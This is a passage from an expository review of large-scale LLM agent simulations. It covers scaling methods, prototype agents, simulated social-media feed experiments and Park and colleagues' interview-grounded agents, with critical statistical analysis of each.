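distance(A, B) ≤ *r* + *v* × (*k* + 1)

where *r* is how far an agent can see, *v* is the top speed in squares per step, and *k* is the number of steps by which A is ahead of B. If the top speed is one square per step, an agent that is ten steps ahead must wait for anyone within 15 squares. If the nearest other agent is 60 squares away, it can get about nine minutes ahead.

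Letting agents move on without all waiting for each step to end made a full simulated day with 25 agents run 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast. With 500 agents in a busy hour, the speed-up reached 4.15 times. But the larger town consisted of copies of Smallville placed side by side, with agents replaying recorded days, so agents in different copies never interacted. In a single town of 500 agents, more of them would have to wait for one another.

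The simulation's results should not change, since the rule makes an agent wait whenever another could affect it. But a company that charges by the token would charge the same amount. The method saves money only for researchers who run the model on their own or rented processors, which would otherwise sit idle.

The method also depends on distance between agents. Xie and colleagues say their rules could be extended to social networks, but on a platform with a recommender system, a post can reach almost any user at the next step, so few agents could safely run ahead of the others.

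### Spreading the work across machines

*A Parallelized Framework for Simulating Large-Scale LLM Agents with Realistic Environments* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSociety, a simulated city that can hold tens of thousands of agents. Agents walk, drive or take buses and taxis on real street maps. They work for firms, spend their wages, pay taxes and send messages to people nearby or in their social network. Ordinary programs calculate the traffic, wages and taxes, so the language model doesn't have to.

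In an early version, each agent ran as a separate process with its own network connections, and large populations exhausted the computer's memory and ports. Zhang and colleagues therefore put agents into groups that share a process and its connections. As in OASIS, other agents can continue while one waits for an answer. A message service gives every agent its own channel, so any agent can write to any other.

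A shared clock synchronizes the agents with the city. Each round of decisions covers 300 seconds of city time, however long the language model takes to answer. Without this rule, a slow answer would let a bus travel further before its passenger could make another decision.

A round with 30,000 agents split into eight groups took 252 seconds on 24 processors, slightly faster than real time. With four groups, a round took 327 seconds, and with 16 the run failed because too many requests to the model went unanswered. Each agent made about one call to the model per round, using about 410 tokens. At the price used above, simulating a million agents for a full day of 288 rounds would cost about $11,800.

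The 30,000 agents in this test together made only about 71 calls to the message system per round, so the speed is weak evidence of how fast the simulation would run with agents that talk a lot.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a realistic city makes the agents more realistic. They compared the agents' behaviour with records of the movements and intentions of 169 Beijing residents. In one version the agents used the simulated city, and in the other the language model made up the destinations, distances and travel times. The table gives the error on each measure, along with the results of Act2Loc, a conventional program for generating movements.

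| Measure | Model makes up the city | Simulated city | Act2Loc |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widely people travel | 0.427 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Places visited per day | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| Number of intentions per day | 0.158 | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| Sequence of intentions | 0.241 | 0.094 | 0.391 |
| Time given to each intention | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.040 |

The map helped most with distances, which the language model had been estimating without one. But Act2Loc, a conventional program, matched people's movements almost as well as the agents did. The agents were better mainly at matching what people intended to do, especially the order in which they did it. Someone who only needs to know how far residents travel could use Act2Loc and avoid the cost of a language model.

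*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used the city for social experiments with more than 10,000 agents and five million interactions. The experiments covered polarisation, inflammatory messages, universal basic income and hurricanes, and the researchers report that the results agree with real-world experiments. As with S³, the real-world results may already have been in the language model's training data.

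*YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides up to 100,000 agents among several machines. To save researchers time, it also writes the simulation code from a scenario the user describes in ordinary language, and it comes with 50 ready-made scenarios, from bank reserves to court trials. However, users who cannot program will find it hard to notice mistakes in the generated rules.

Distributing the work across processors keeps the agents as complex as before, but the total number of tokens also stays the same. Twice as many agents still need twice as many processors or twice as much time.

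### Language models for a few users, rules for the rest

On social media, a few accounts attract much of the attention. *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024) therefore uses language models only for core users in a simulation of social movements. Ordinary users follow the simple rules of a traditional agent-based model, which cost almost nothing to run. If 1 per cent of the million agents in the opening example used a language model, the cost would fall from $4,000 to $40 a day.

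In one classic rule, each user's opinion is a number from −1 to 1. A user with opinion *x* who encounters opinion *y* moves part of the way towards it, but only if the two are already fairly close:

new *x* = *x* + μ(*y* − *x*), if |*y* − *x*| < ε

With μ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, a user at 0.2 who reads a post at 0.6 moves to 0.3. A post at 0.8 has no effect because it is too far from the user's opinion.

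To apply such a rule, the software has to turn a core user's post into a number, so a witty post and a dull one with the same opinion have the same effect on everyone who follows the rule. Using rules for most of the population also brings back the problem that Larooij and Törnberg describe in older models, where different rules can produce the same overall pattern.

The researcher must also decide in advance who will be influential. That is reasonable for a politician with a million followers but excludes an unknown user whose video suddenly spreads nationwide. The software could switch such a user from rules to a language model when the video starts to spread, but the rules would first have to produce a video that others would want to share.

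### One agent answering for many

Another way to make fewer calls to the language model is to ask it about one simulated person, called a prototype agent, and use the answer for many similar people. AgentTorch, software by Ayush Chopra and colleagues for simulating populations of millions, does this. *OpenCity* (2024) also groups agents when it writes prompts, and schedules its requests more efficiently. *OpenCity* reports a 600-fold gain in efficiency and simulates the daily activities of 10,000 city residents.

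A related method trains a small program, which takes little compute to run, to imitate the language model's answers. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced Light Society, the largest of these simulations by number of agents. A later study adapted this kind of program from Light Society and compared it with prototypes.

Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026, *APS*) simulated public reaction to an invented chemical attack on a subway. In each of eight rounds, the agents received news and chose one of five responses. Their profiles came from about 90,000 people who answered the World Values Survey. To create larger populations, the researchers made slightly altered versions of these profiles.

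The software finds the agents with the most unusual profiles and queries the language model about each of them in every round. It sorts the rest into groups with similar profiles and queries the model about a few prototypes from each group. It then estimates every other agent's behaviour from a weighted average of the responses for the prototypes most like it. If prototypes with 70 per cent of the weight avoid the subway, the software records a 70 per cent chance that the agent avoids it too, and in the next round it treats the agent as having avoided it.

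This introduces a bias whenever prototypes differ from the people they represent. To correct it, the software picks some of the remaining agents at random and asks the language model about them as well. It then adjusts the total:

corrected share = average predicted share + (1/*N*) Σ (actual − predicted) / ψ

Here *N* is the number of agents, and the sum runs over the agents the software checked. "Actual" is 1 if the agent chose the response in question and 0 if not, and ψ is the probability that the software would check that agent.

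For example, suppose the prototypes predict that 60 per cent of 1,000 agents will avoid the subway. The software checks 50 agents, each selected with a probability of 0.05, so each one stands for 20. The prototypes predict that 30 of the 50 will avoid the subway, but only 25 do. The correction is −5 × 20 / 1,000, or −10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 50 per cent. The checks also show which groups the prototypes predict badly, and those groups get more prototypes in the next round.

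Zheng and colleagues compared the results with full simulations that asked the language model about every agent in every round. They measured the difference between the two sets of responses by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

where *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

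| Agents | Calls in a full simulation | Calls with prototypes | Divergence | Agents with the right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 20,800 | 0.014 | 66% |
| 100,000 | 800,000 | 172,000 | 0.021 | 64% |
| 1 million | 8 million | 83,400 | 0.062 | 52% |
| 10 million | 80 million | 209,900 | 0.094 | 54% |

The largest run used 381 times fewer calls than a full simulation. It took about 27 hours, compared with nearly ten days for the full simulation. The running time fell by less than the number of calls because grouping the agents and keeping records took most of the time.

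A divergence of 0.094 is a substantial error, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as low. With two possible responses, a 70–30 split and a 30–70 split have a divergence of 0.08 or 0.12, depending on the base of the logarithm. The trained substitute adapted from Light Society did worse, at 0.264. Differences in error between the runs cannot be attributed to population size alone, because the two larger runs also used a different language model and asked about a much smaller share of the agents.

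In a test with 10,000 agents and the same number of calls, the correction reduced the divergence from 0.075 to 0.019. But it applies only to the totals. The software carries the uncorrected responses of individual agents into the next round, and in the largest run nearly half of those responses were wrong. A researcher could use such a run to estimate how many people avoid the subway, but not to follow a rumour from one person to the next.

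Rare opinions can also be lost. The software protects agents with unusual profiles, but an agent with an ordinary profile can hold an unusual opinion. Unless the software happens to run a query about that agent, the opinions of the nearest prototypes will override the agent's own.

Even a perfect match would show only that the prototypes reproduce the language model's answers. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a biased model's errors may persist at the larger scale.

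### Modelling the crowd as well as its members

A simulation can also make fewer language model calls by giving agents a summary of the public mood instead of many separate posts. In an earlier system called MF-LLM, one language model writes what the currently active users do, based on their personalities, the latest news and the summary. Another model then updates the summary based on what they did, and the cycle repeats.

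Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation*, show why such a system tends to drift. Suppose that agents lean slightly towards the majority, so that on average its share of their actions exceeds its present share of opinion by at least η. Suppose also that the summary understates the majority by at most ε. Then, at each step without news,

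expected change in the majority's share ≥ η − ε

If η is 1 percentage point and ε is 0.2, the majority gains at least 0.8 points per step on average. A majority of 60 per cent would reach 76 per cent after 20 steps if the lean stayed the same. Real people also conform, but their doubts can build up for a long time before they change sides, and a summary of what they have said does not show how many are close to switching.

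M²Sim also tracks the share of people in each state of opinion. A neural network predicts how these shares will change and assigns a state to each active user. The language model then writes the user's action based on that state, the user's personality, the news and the public mood. During training, the network predicts several steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, so it learns to avoid errors that grow over time.

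On real online events, M²Sim reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 1.249 to 0.309 in long simulations and from 1.643 to 0.543 in cases where opinion reversed. It remained stable for up to 40,000 interactions, compared with about 300 for MF-LLM.

The remaining error is large. If the public were split 50–50, a divergence of 0.309 would correspond to predicting a split of about 84–16, and 1.249 to about 98–2 (with natural logarithms). M²Sim also needs records of real events for training, and each simulation starts with a short stretch of real data. This makes it less useful for an event unlike any in the records. It also does not simulate continuous lives, because the network assigns states to whoever is active at each step instead of following a particular person, as Smallville does with Klaus.

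Prototypes can drift too, because mistakes from one round enter the next round's prompts. In an eight-round test with 10,000 agents, Zheng and colleagues found that the divergence peaked at 0.094 and ended at 0.015, so the errors did not keep growing. The test was too short to show what would happen over a simulated month.

### What more agents can add

Copying an answer to more agents adds no information. Suppose a researcher asks a language model about 1,000 independently chosen agents, and half of them support a policy. The standard error of that share is

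√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. If the software copies each answer to 1,000 similar agents, the simulation has a million agents. Putting a million into the formula gives an error of 0.05 points, but the real error is still 1.6, because only 1,000 answers went into the result.

Zheng and colleagues' paper gives a falsely precise result for its ten-million-agent run: 54.40 per cent of agents had the right response, with a 95 per cent interval from 54.37 to 54.43. The interval has the width expected for ten million independent agents. But the agents are altered versions of about 90,000 survey respondents, and the software called the language model only about 26,000 times per round. The result of a second run with different prototypes could easily fall outside the interval.

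Asking about every agent separately would not fully solve the problem, because all the answers come from the same language model. If the model misunderstands the news, it may make the same mistake for thousands of agents. When the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between agents' answers is only 0.01, 1,000 agents give an estimate about as precise as 91 independent agents would, and a million give one about as precise as 100 would. The standard error for an evenly split question therefore cannot fall below 5 percentage points. A constant bias, such as the politeness of Smallville's agents, is worse because it remains in the average however many agents there are and does not show up in the standard error.

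Using several language models can at least reveal such errors. *EconSimulacra* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) simulated only 30 households, which shopped, travelled and posted on social media for nine days. The simulation was run ten times with each of four models. In every case, sales at a pizza restaurant rose with the number of posts about it up to a point, after which the effect weakened, partly because of crowding. But the measure of this weakening ranged from −0.085 to −0.416 depending on the model. A simulation using only one of these models would not have shown that difference, even with a million agents.

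Those 40 runs involved about 260,000 hourly household decisions, fewer than the 600,000 activations in OASIS's single run with a million agents. For many questions, repeating a small simulation with different models is a better use of the same budget.

Large populations are useful when the outcome depends on who is connected to whom, as when a rumour spreads through a city. But the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of agents. Smallville's 25 agents form 300 pairs, while a million agents form about 500 billion. If each of the million agents made 20 model calls a day, and every call brought together a different pair, only 0.004 per cent of the pairs would meet in a day.

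Real people meet only a tiny fraction of the population, so a simulation needs only the pairs who would plausibly meet. The language model writes what two people say to each other, but researchers have to supply the map, follower network or recommender system that determines who meets. If they connect the wrong people, cheaper model calls will only produce more conversations that would never have taken place.

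## Small simulated platforms and experiments on their rules

Some researchers experiment on the rules that decide who sees whom. They simulate a platform with a few hundred agents, change one rule, such as the order of posts in the feed, and run the simulation again. Outside researchers can rarely do this on a real platform. A company can give some users a new feed in an A/B test, but that does not show what would happen if everyone had it, because users react to one another.

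### Three feeds on a day in 2020

*Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) compared three feeds for a platform like Twitter. Its 500 agents were based on Twitter users who had answered the 2020 American National Election Study, a large survey of political attitudes. The software turned each person's answers into sentences such as "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020". It mentioned politicians and groups only if the person felt strongly about them, and left out politics altogether for people who never discussed it online. GPT-3.5 then added a name, hobbies and personality traits. The survey also determined which news outlets an agent read and how often it was active.

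Each agent followed 30 others. With *P* as an agent's party leaning, from −1 to 1, the chance that agents *i* and *j* were connected was proportional to

1 − |*P*ᵢ − *P*ⱼ|^*H*

where *H* controls how much political distance matters. The formula is negative for agents more than 1 apart, which presumably means that strong partisans on opposite sides never followed each other.

The agents shared and discussed news stories from 1 July 2020. The first feed showed popular posts from followed accounts, and the second showed popular posts from everyone. The third used a "bridging" algorithm, which ranked each post by how many likes it got from the party opposed to its author's.

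Perspective API, a program that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is, scored the posts for toxicity. To measure contact between the parties, Törnberg and colleagues used the E–I index:

E–I = (*E* − *I*) / (*E* + *I*)

Here *E* is the number of interactions between the parties and *I* is the number within a party. The index runs from −1, when all contact stays within a party, to 1, when all contact is between parties. The table shows the index converted to the share of interactions that crossed party lines.

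| Feed | Toxicity | Cross-party comments | Cross-party likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular posts from followed accounts | 0.09 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Popular posts from everyone | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Posts liked by the other party | 0.07 | 66.5% | 41% |

The bridging feed produced the most contact and the least hostility. It favoured topics that cut across party lines, such as LGBTQ representation in country music.

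The prompts contributed to this result. They instructed agents to like only posts they endorsed, so a feed ranked by the other party's likes was bound to favour posts that both sides could accept. They also instructed each agent to comment on a post that would provoke an emotional reaction, and allowed it to swear, threaten and make personal attacks. Such permission may be necessary, since *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) lists toxic behaviour among the things language-model agents still struggle to reproduce, but it makes the level of toxicity depend on the prompts' wording. The comparison between feeds is more reliable, because all three used the same prompts.

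Törnberg and colleagues call the findings preliminary. They report one figure per feed, with no measure of how much it varies between runs, and only 30 per cent of the agents liked or commented on anything. They also meant the date to fall just after GPT-3.5's training data ended, but the data ran into 2021, so memorisation is a possible problem, as it was for S³.

### A platform with almost no features

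In that study, the agents could not change whom they followed. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) let the network grow during the simulation. Earlier that year, they had criticised the field for weak validation.

Their 500 agents are also based on the election survey, and GPT-4o-mini generates their behaviour. At each of 10,000 steps, the software picks one agent at random, so each agent gets about 20 turns. The agent sees ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five from other accounts, with a preference for posts with many reposts. It can repost one of them or write a post about one of ten news headlines. After a repost, the software gives the model the author's biography and follower count, and the model decides whether the agent follows that author.

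The prompts contain the agent's profile, recent posts and news. Larooij and Törnberg do not describe the agents as planning or reflecting, so an agent's past affects its behavior mainly through the accounts it has chosen to follow.

Three familiar problems appeared, the first of which was partisan division. The E–I index for follower links averaged −0.84 over five runs, so only about 8 per cent of links among Democrats and Republicans crossed party lines.

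The second was unequal attention, which they measured with the Gini coefficient:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*² × average *x*)

where *x*ᵢ is the number of followers of user *i*, and *n* is the number of users. *G* is 0 if everyone has the same number and close to 1 if one user has nearly all of them. It came to 0.83 for followers, and the top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of them. For reposts it was 0.94. Some inequality would arise by chance, especially for reposts, because the average post received only 1.1. Distributing the same numbers at random would give about 0.21 for followers and 0.50 for reposts, so the simulated values are still far above chance.

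The third problem, an advantage for extreme users, was barely present. The correlation between how partisan an agent was and how many followers it had was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in follower numbers. In one of the five runs the correlation was 0.01.

Larooij and Törnberg attribute the results to a feedback loop. Agents repost what appeals to their partisan feelings and follow the agents who wrote it, and this determines what they and their followers see next. The platform selected half of every feed partly by popularity, so their statement that the problems arose "in the absence of recommendation algorithms" is not quite right. Selecting by popularity is a very simple algorithm, but their first intervention shows how much it mattered.

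### Six changes to the rules

Larooij and Törnberg tested a more extreme version of each change than a company would be likely to adopt. The first four changes applied only to the five posts from accounts the agent did not follow.

| Rule for the feed or display | Followers of the most-followed user | Division between parties | Inequality of attention | Advantage of extreme users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
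| Original platform | 203 | E–I −0.84 | Gini 0.83 (followers) | Correlation 0.11 (followers) |
| Newest posts first | 56 | No improvement | Much lower (0.51) | Larger |
| Less-reposted posts favoured | 132 | No clear change | Lower | No clear change |
| Posts from the other party favoured | 188 | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Constructive posts favoured | 168 | Slightly lower (−0.74) | Slightly higher | Much smaller |
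| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | Little change | Slightly higher | Little change |

Showing the newest posts first had the largest effect, because popular posts no longer gained extra exposure. The Gini coefficient for reposts fell from 0.94 to 0.73. Much of the inequality on the original platform therefore came from its ranking rule, contrary to the claim that such problems can arise without an algorithm. The division between parties was just as strong without the rule, so the rule did not cause it. The new order also increased the advantage of extreme users, which Larooij and Törnberg suggest is because extreme posts stand out more in an unfiltered feed.

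For the fourth change, software scored posts for qualities such as empathy and reasoning. This was the only intervention that substantially weakened the link between partisanship and attention. But few posts scored highly, so attention became more concentrated on those few. The share of cross-party links rose from about 8 per cent to 13 per cent, a level that one of the five runs of the original platform had also reached.

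Favouring posts from the other party had little effect, because agents kept engaging with their own side. Hiding the counts made agents less selective. They took 82 per cent of their opportunities to follow someone, up from 74 per cent. On the original platform, they had often mentioned follower counts when giving their reasons. Without biographies, the share of opportunities they took fell to 69 per cent.

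The 2023 bridging feed had seemed far more promising, but the two results are compatible. The earlier study controlled the whole feed and counted reactions to its posts. The later one was a more demanding test because it changed half the feed and measured whom the agents chose to follow.

A company would also want to know whether people would still use the new feed, since real users often engage less with a chronological one. In the simulation, agents posted or reposted on 99.9 per cent of their turns, whereas many real users only read. The agents had no realistic way to lose interest, and Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that their model leaves out the user's experience.

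They regard the measured effects as upper limits on what the same changes could achieve on real platforms, because they made the changes so extreme. This holds only if real users are no easier to influence than the agents. If the agents are more stubbornly partisan than real users, a feed with more posts from the other side could work better on a real platform than it did in the simulation.

### Networks among agents that post, reshare or do nothing

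Ferraro, Galli and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations*, based their agents on people's tweets, with no survey. They took 100 users from the 2020 American election, 73 Republicans and 27 Democrats, and used a language model to infer their personalities and interests from what they had tweeted. In each of ten rounds, every agent saw posts that either matched its preferences or were selected at random, then wrote a post, reshared one or did nothing.

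Agents reshared 51 per cent of the time when shown matching posts and about 8 per cent of the time when shown random ones. With random posts, they wrote something new in about 90 per cent of cases. Ferraro and colleagues built a network linking the agents to those whose posts they reshared. The matching feed produced 10 per cent fewer links between the parties than the threshold for a network without segregation, while the random feeds produced 4 to 6 per cent more than that threshold.

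They conclude that personalised feeds encourage echo chambers, groups that hear mainly their own opinions. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the experiment was small. Each run had 100 agents and ten rounds, for a total of 1,000 decisions. The random feeds produced only about 80 reshares each, compared with about 500 for the matching feed, and segregation is harder to detect with so few links. They also ran the matching feed only once.

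In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, by contrast, the parties stayed apart even without ranking by popularity. One likely reason is that half of each feed still came from accounts the agent had chosen to follow. Ferraro and colleagues' random feed did not depend on such choices.

Much of the same group then let agents follow one another, as well as like, dislike and comment, in *Can Generative Agent-Based Modeling Replicate the Friendship Paradox in Social Media Simulations?* (Orlando, Russo and colleagues, 2025). The software suggested accounts to follow by comparing embeddings of their posts. Each agent had a short-term and a long-term memory, as in RecAgent, but which of its posts it kept depended on their popularity and age. Because language models tend to repeat themselves, the simulation ended after the agents had produced 100 posts that nearly duplicated earlier ones.

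The friendship paradox is the finding that most people have fewer friends than their friends have on average. It arises because popular people appear on many friends' lists. If follower counts have the average μ and the variance σ², and each follow counts once, the average follower count of a followed account is

μ + σ² / μ

In a group where one person has three friends and the other three are friends only with that person, the average person has 1.5 friends, but the average friend has 2.

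Orlando and colleagues simulated 100 users from the election data and 100 from discussions of the QAnon conspiracy theory, running each simulation three times. In the election simulation, 86 per cent of agents had fewer followers than the accounts they followed had on average, compared with 82 per cent in the QAnon simulation. Agents also tended to get fewer reshares than the accounts they followed. Orlando and colleagues conclude that this kind of simulation can reproduce network-wide patterns.

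This test is lenient because, as the formula shows, the average account that people follow has more followers than the average user in any network where follower counts vary, even if everyone follows at random. Somewhat better evidence comes from the election simulation, where only 41 per cent of agents had fewer followers than their own followers had on average. Agents therefore tended to follow accounts more popular than themselves, as people do. But a one-line rule that favours popular accounts would have the same effect.

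Orlando and colleagues also found that weak ties contribute most to the paradox, as in real networks. In their simulation, 72 per cent of agents had fewer followers than the followed account they interacted with most, while 86 per cent had fewer than the average across all the accounts they followed. Averaging could explain part of this difference, because a longer list is more likely to include a very popular account that raises the average.

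### Different profiles on the same platform

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) is the most direct test of *Can We Fix Social Media?*, which Törnberg co-wrote. The study kept the same platform but shortened the agents' profiles in three steps, removing first the sentences about whom the agent loves and hates, then the sentence about its party, and finally the sentence about its vote. Even the shortest profile still described the agent as, for example, "slightly liberal" and listed the issues it considered important.

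With full profiles, almost no links crossed party lines. Removing the first two kinds of sentence from the profiles made the largest difference. When all three kinds were removed, the share of cross-party links approached the 21.5 per cent that another study had found among American legislators on Twitter. Legislators are not typical users, so this is only a rough benchmark. The platform's rules were the same throughout, so they cannot alone explain the near-total division.

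The agents were already too partisan before they interacted. In a questionnaire, every Democratic agent with a full profile called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. The gap between their feelings towards the two parties was 15 points wider, on a 100-point scale, than among the people they represented. Removing the sentences about love and hate corrected this gap but left the network as divided as before. An agent can therefore match its human counterpart on a survey question and still differ from that person in whom it chooses to follow.

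Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is the way survey answers become instructions. A survey records a person's party but not how often they think about it, whereas "You are a strong Democrat" is in the prompt for every decision. Adding a love or hatred of soccer to each profile did not reduce the influence of politics. Removing the partisan sentences only from the public biographies also did little, which fits the 2025 finding that hiding biographies had a weak effect.

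This weakens the 2025 conclusion that the division may be rooted in the structure of social media. Michailidis and colleagues tried the different profiles with two feeds, one that showed the newest posts first and one that showed posts from the other party, and found similar effects in both. It is still unclear whether the six interventions would work better among less partisan agents, so the obvious next step is to repeat all six with the shorter profiles.

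### Other models, other wording and simpler rules

Larooij and Törnberg reran the original platform simulation with a Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 and saw the same broad patterns, but they report results for the six interventions only with GPT-4o-mini. Michailidis and colleagues found that the effect of the profiles held across four models, including GPT-5.4-mini.

Such agreement is not guaranteed. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Writing the same profile as a bullet list instead of a paragraph lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2. The format changed cooperation by about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1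 with DeepSeek-v3.2, so a researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format does not matter.

Their simulated social network, made up of 100 agents with fixed opinions about AI regulation, was less fragile. When agents started with slightly more like-minded neighbours, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46 to 54 per cent. Doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised it from 54 to 57 per cent, while the length of the agents' memory made no significant difference. These shifts are modest, but most of the effects of the six interventions were too. Ye and colleagues want the strictest checks for claims about policies and platform design. Because no study can test everything, they recommend starting with the choices most likely to affect the claim.

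A simpler model would be another way to check the result. Larooij and Törnberg argue that their feedback loop would have been hard to capture without language models, because it involves both culture and network structure. Yet two rules can describe most of it: agents mainly repost their own side, and they often follow the people they repost. With a feed that favours popular posts, these rules should produce both division and unequal attention. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tests a proposed rule by changing it and measuring the effect. A researcher could easily do this in a rule-based version, for example by varying the strength of partisanship to see when the network divides. Each run would take seconds, while Larooij and Törnberg's simulation took several hours per run. Language models are more useful for testing a feed that favours constructive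 posts, because the agents have to respond to what a post says.

Li and Tao (2026), in *Position*, raise the broader problem that a simulation can be believable without being faithful to what it simulates. Larooij and Törnberg anticipate this kind of criticism, saying they wanted to study general mechanisms and did not try to match a real platform closely. They call their findings a starting point. This is a reasonable defence of the simulation as a source of hypotheses, but it gives much less support to their suggestion that meaningful reform may require rebuilding the architecture of social media.

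Researchers can test such hypotheses by publishing a simulation's prediction before anyone runs the experiment with people. Li and colleagues, who tested news feeds on OASIS, propose this and offer one of their own results as a candidate. Their agents reacted to news 0.35 times per step when the posts carried celebrities' names, and 0.23 times when the same posts carried the names of news outlets. They know of no comparable study with people, so an experiment could still contradict this result.

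## Agents built from interviews with 1,052 people

The agents on these small platforms were based on survey answers or tweets, summarized in a short profile. In a later study, Joon Sung Park and a larger group gave each agent the transcript of a two-hour interview with a real person, then compared the agent's answers with that person's. The study first appeared in November 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. The current version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), rebuilds the agents with a newer language model and corrects several errors.

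### From a paragraph to a transcript

The participants were American adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each spoke to an AI interviewer named Isabella, which is also the name of the cafe worker in Smallville. The interviewer followed a script from the American Voices Project, an earlier interview study, so the researchers could not tailor the questions to their own tests. The script opens with "tell me the story of your life" and moves on to work, health, debts, arrests and politics.

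Isabella asked each participant 99 scripted questions and an average of 82 follow-ups, which GPT-4o wrote during the conversation. For example, a participant who mentioned enjoying nature in New Hampshire might be asked about favourite trails. To keep the prompts short, the software gave GPT-4o only the last 5,000 characters of the interview and running notes about the person. These notes were a simple form of Smallville's reflection. Each participant spoke about 6,500 words.

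The first version of the agents also ran on GPT-4o. The software put the whole transcript into every prompt, so it did not need Smallville's formula for choosing among memories. It also had GPT-4o write up to 20 observations about the person from each of four standpoints: psychologist, behavioural economist, political scientist and demographer. For one man, GPT-4o noted his wish for independence when writing as a psychologist, and noted that he was a Republican who supported abortion rights when writing as a political scientist.

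For each question, the model first chose the expert best placed to answer it, and the software added that expert's notes to the transcript. The model then described who might choose each option, gave reasons for each one, weighed them and answered. The agents had no daily plans because they only had to answer questions.

The expert notes contained nothing that was not already in the transcript or the model's general knowledge. Park and colleagues found that the notes made no difference to performance, so the current agents, which run on Claude Opus 5.5, don't use them. Dropping the step-by-step reasoning didn't hurt performance either. The prompt now contains only the transcript and up to four questions. The agents keep only the profile from Smallville's modules, and it is now thousands of words long.

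### What the 85 per cent means

The main test used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as religion, family and government spending. Participants answered it after the interview and again two weeks later. The best-known result, which papers such as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) still cite, is that agents matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as people matched their own. This is a normalised accuracy:

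normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy / person's own consistency after two weeks

In the current version, the GPT-4o agents got 65.6 per cent of answers right, while the participants themselves gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.825. Park and colleagues instead calculate the ratio for each person and then average the results, which gives 0.83. An agent that scores about 85 per cent on this measure therefore gets roughly two answers in three right.

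The fall from 85 to 83 probably comes mostly from a stricter test. Park and colleagues removed 27 of the 177 questions because participants had answered nearly the same ones in the interview, such as whether they were born in the United States. With those questions included, the newer interview agents would score 72.4 per cent instead of 69.4.

The researchers also built agents from less information. The "demographics" agents used a person's ideology, party, race, gender and age, and the "self-description" agents used a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves. The survey agents used a person's other survey answers, but not the one they had to predict.

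| Information given to the agent | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Opus 5.5 | Normalised accuracy, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Self-description | 56.2% | 59.7% | 0.76 |
| Survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% | 0.92 |

Giving every participant the sample's most common answer to each question would be right 59.3 per cent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of about 0.75. An agent that knows five facts about someone has a normalised accuracy of 0.77, only slightly above this baseline. The GPT-4o agents with only demographics scored below it.

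A fairer scale would run from 59.3 per cent to the 79.5 per cent that people themselves score. On that scale, the Opus 5.5 agents with demographics get 5 per cent of the way, those with interviews 50 per cent, and those with both interviews and survey answers 67 per cent. The original GPT-4o interview agents got 31 per cent. The interviews clearly help, but most of the 85 per cent figure can be reached without knowing anything about the individual.

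An agent can also match a person's answers more often than the person does. Suppose someone would answer "agree" 80 per cent of the time and "disagree" otherwise. Two separate answers from that person would match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An agent that always answers "agree" would match 80 per cent of the time, giving it a normalised accuracy of 80/68, or 1.18. A score of 1 therefore does not mean the agent has captured everything predictable about the person.

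### Where the accuracy comes from

Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 check the interview transcripts of 200 participants for answers to the 150 remaining questions. The transcripts contained explicit answers to about 10 per cent of the questions and implied answers to another 31 per cent. For example, one participant had been "on disability for about 17 years", which implied that this person had no supervisor at work. On the questions that the interview neither answered nor clearly implied, the interview agents still did 5 points better than agents given demographics.

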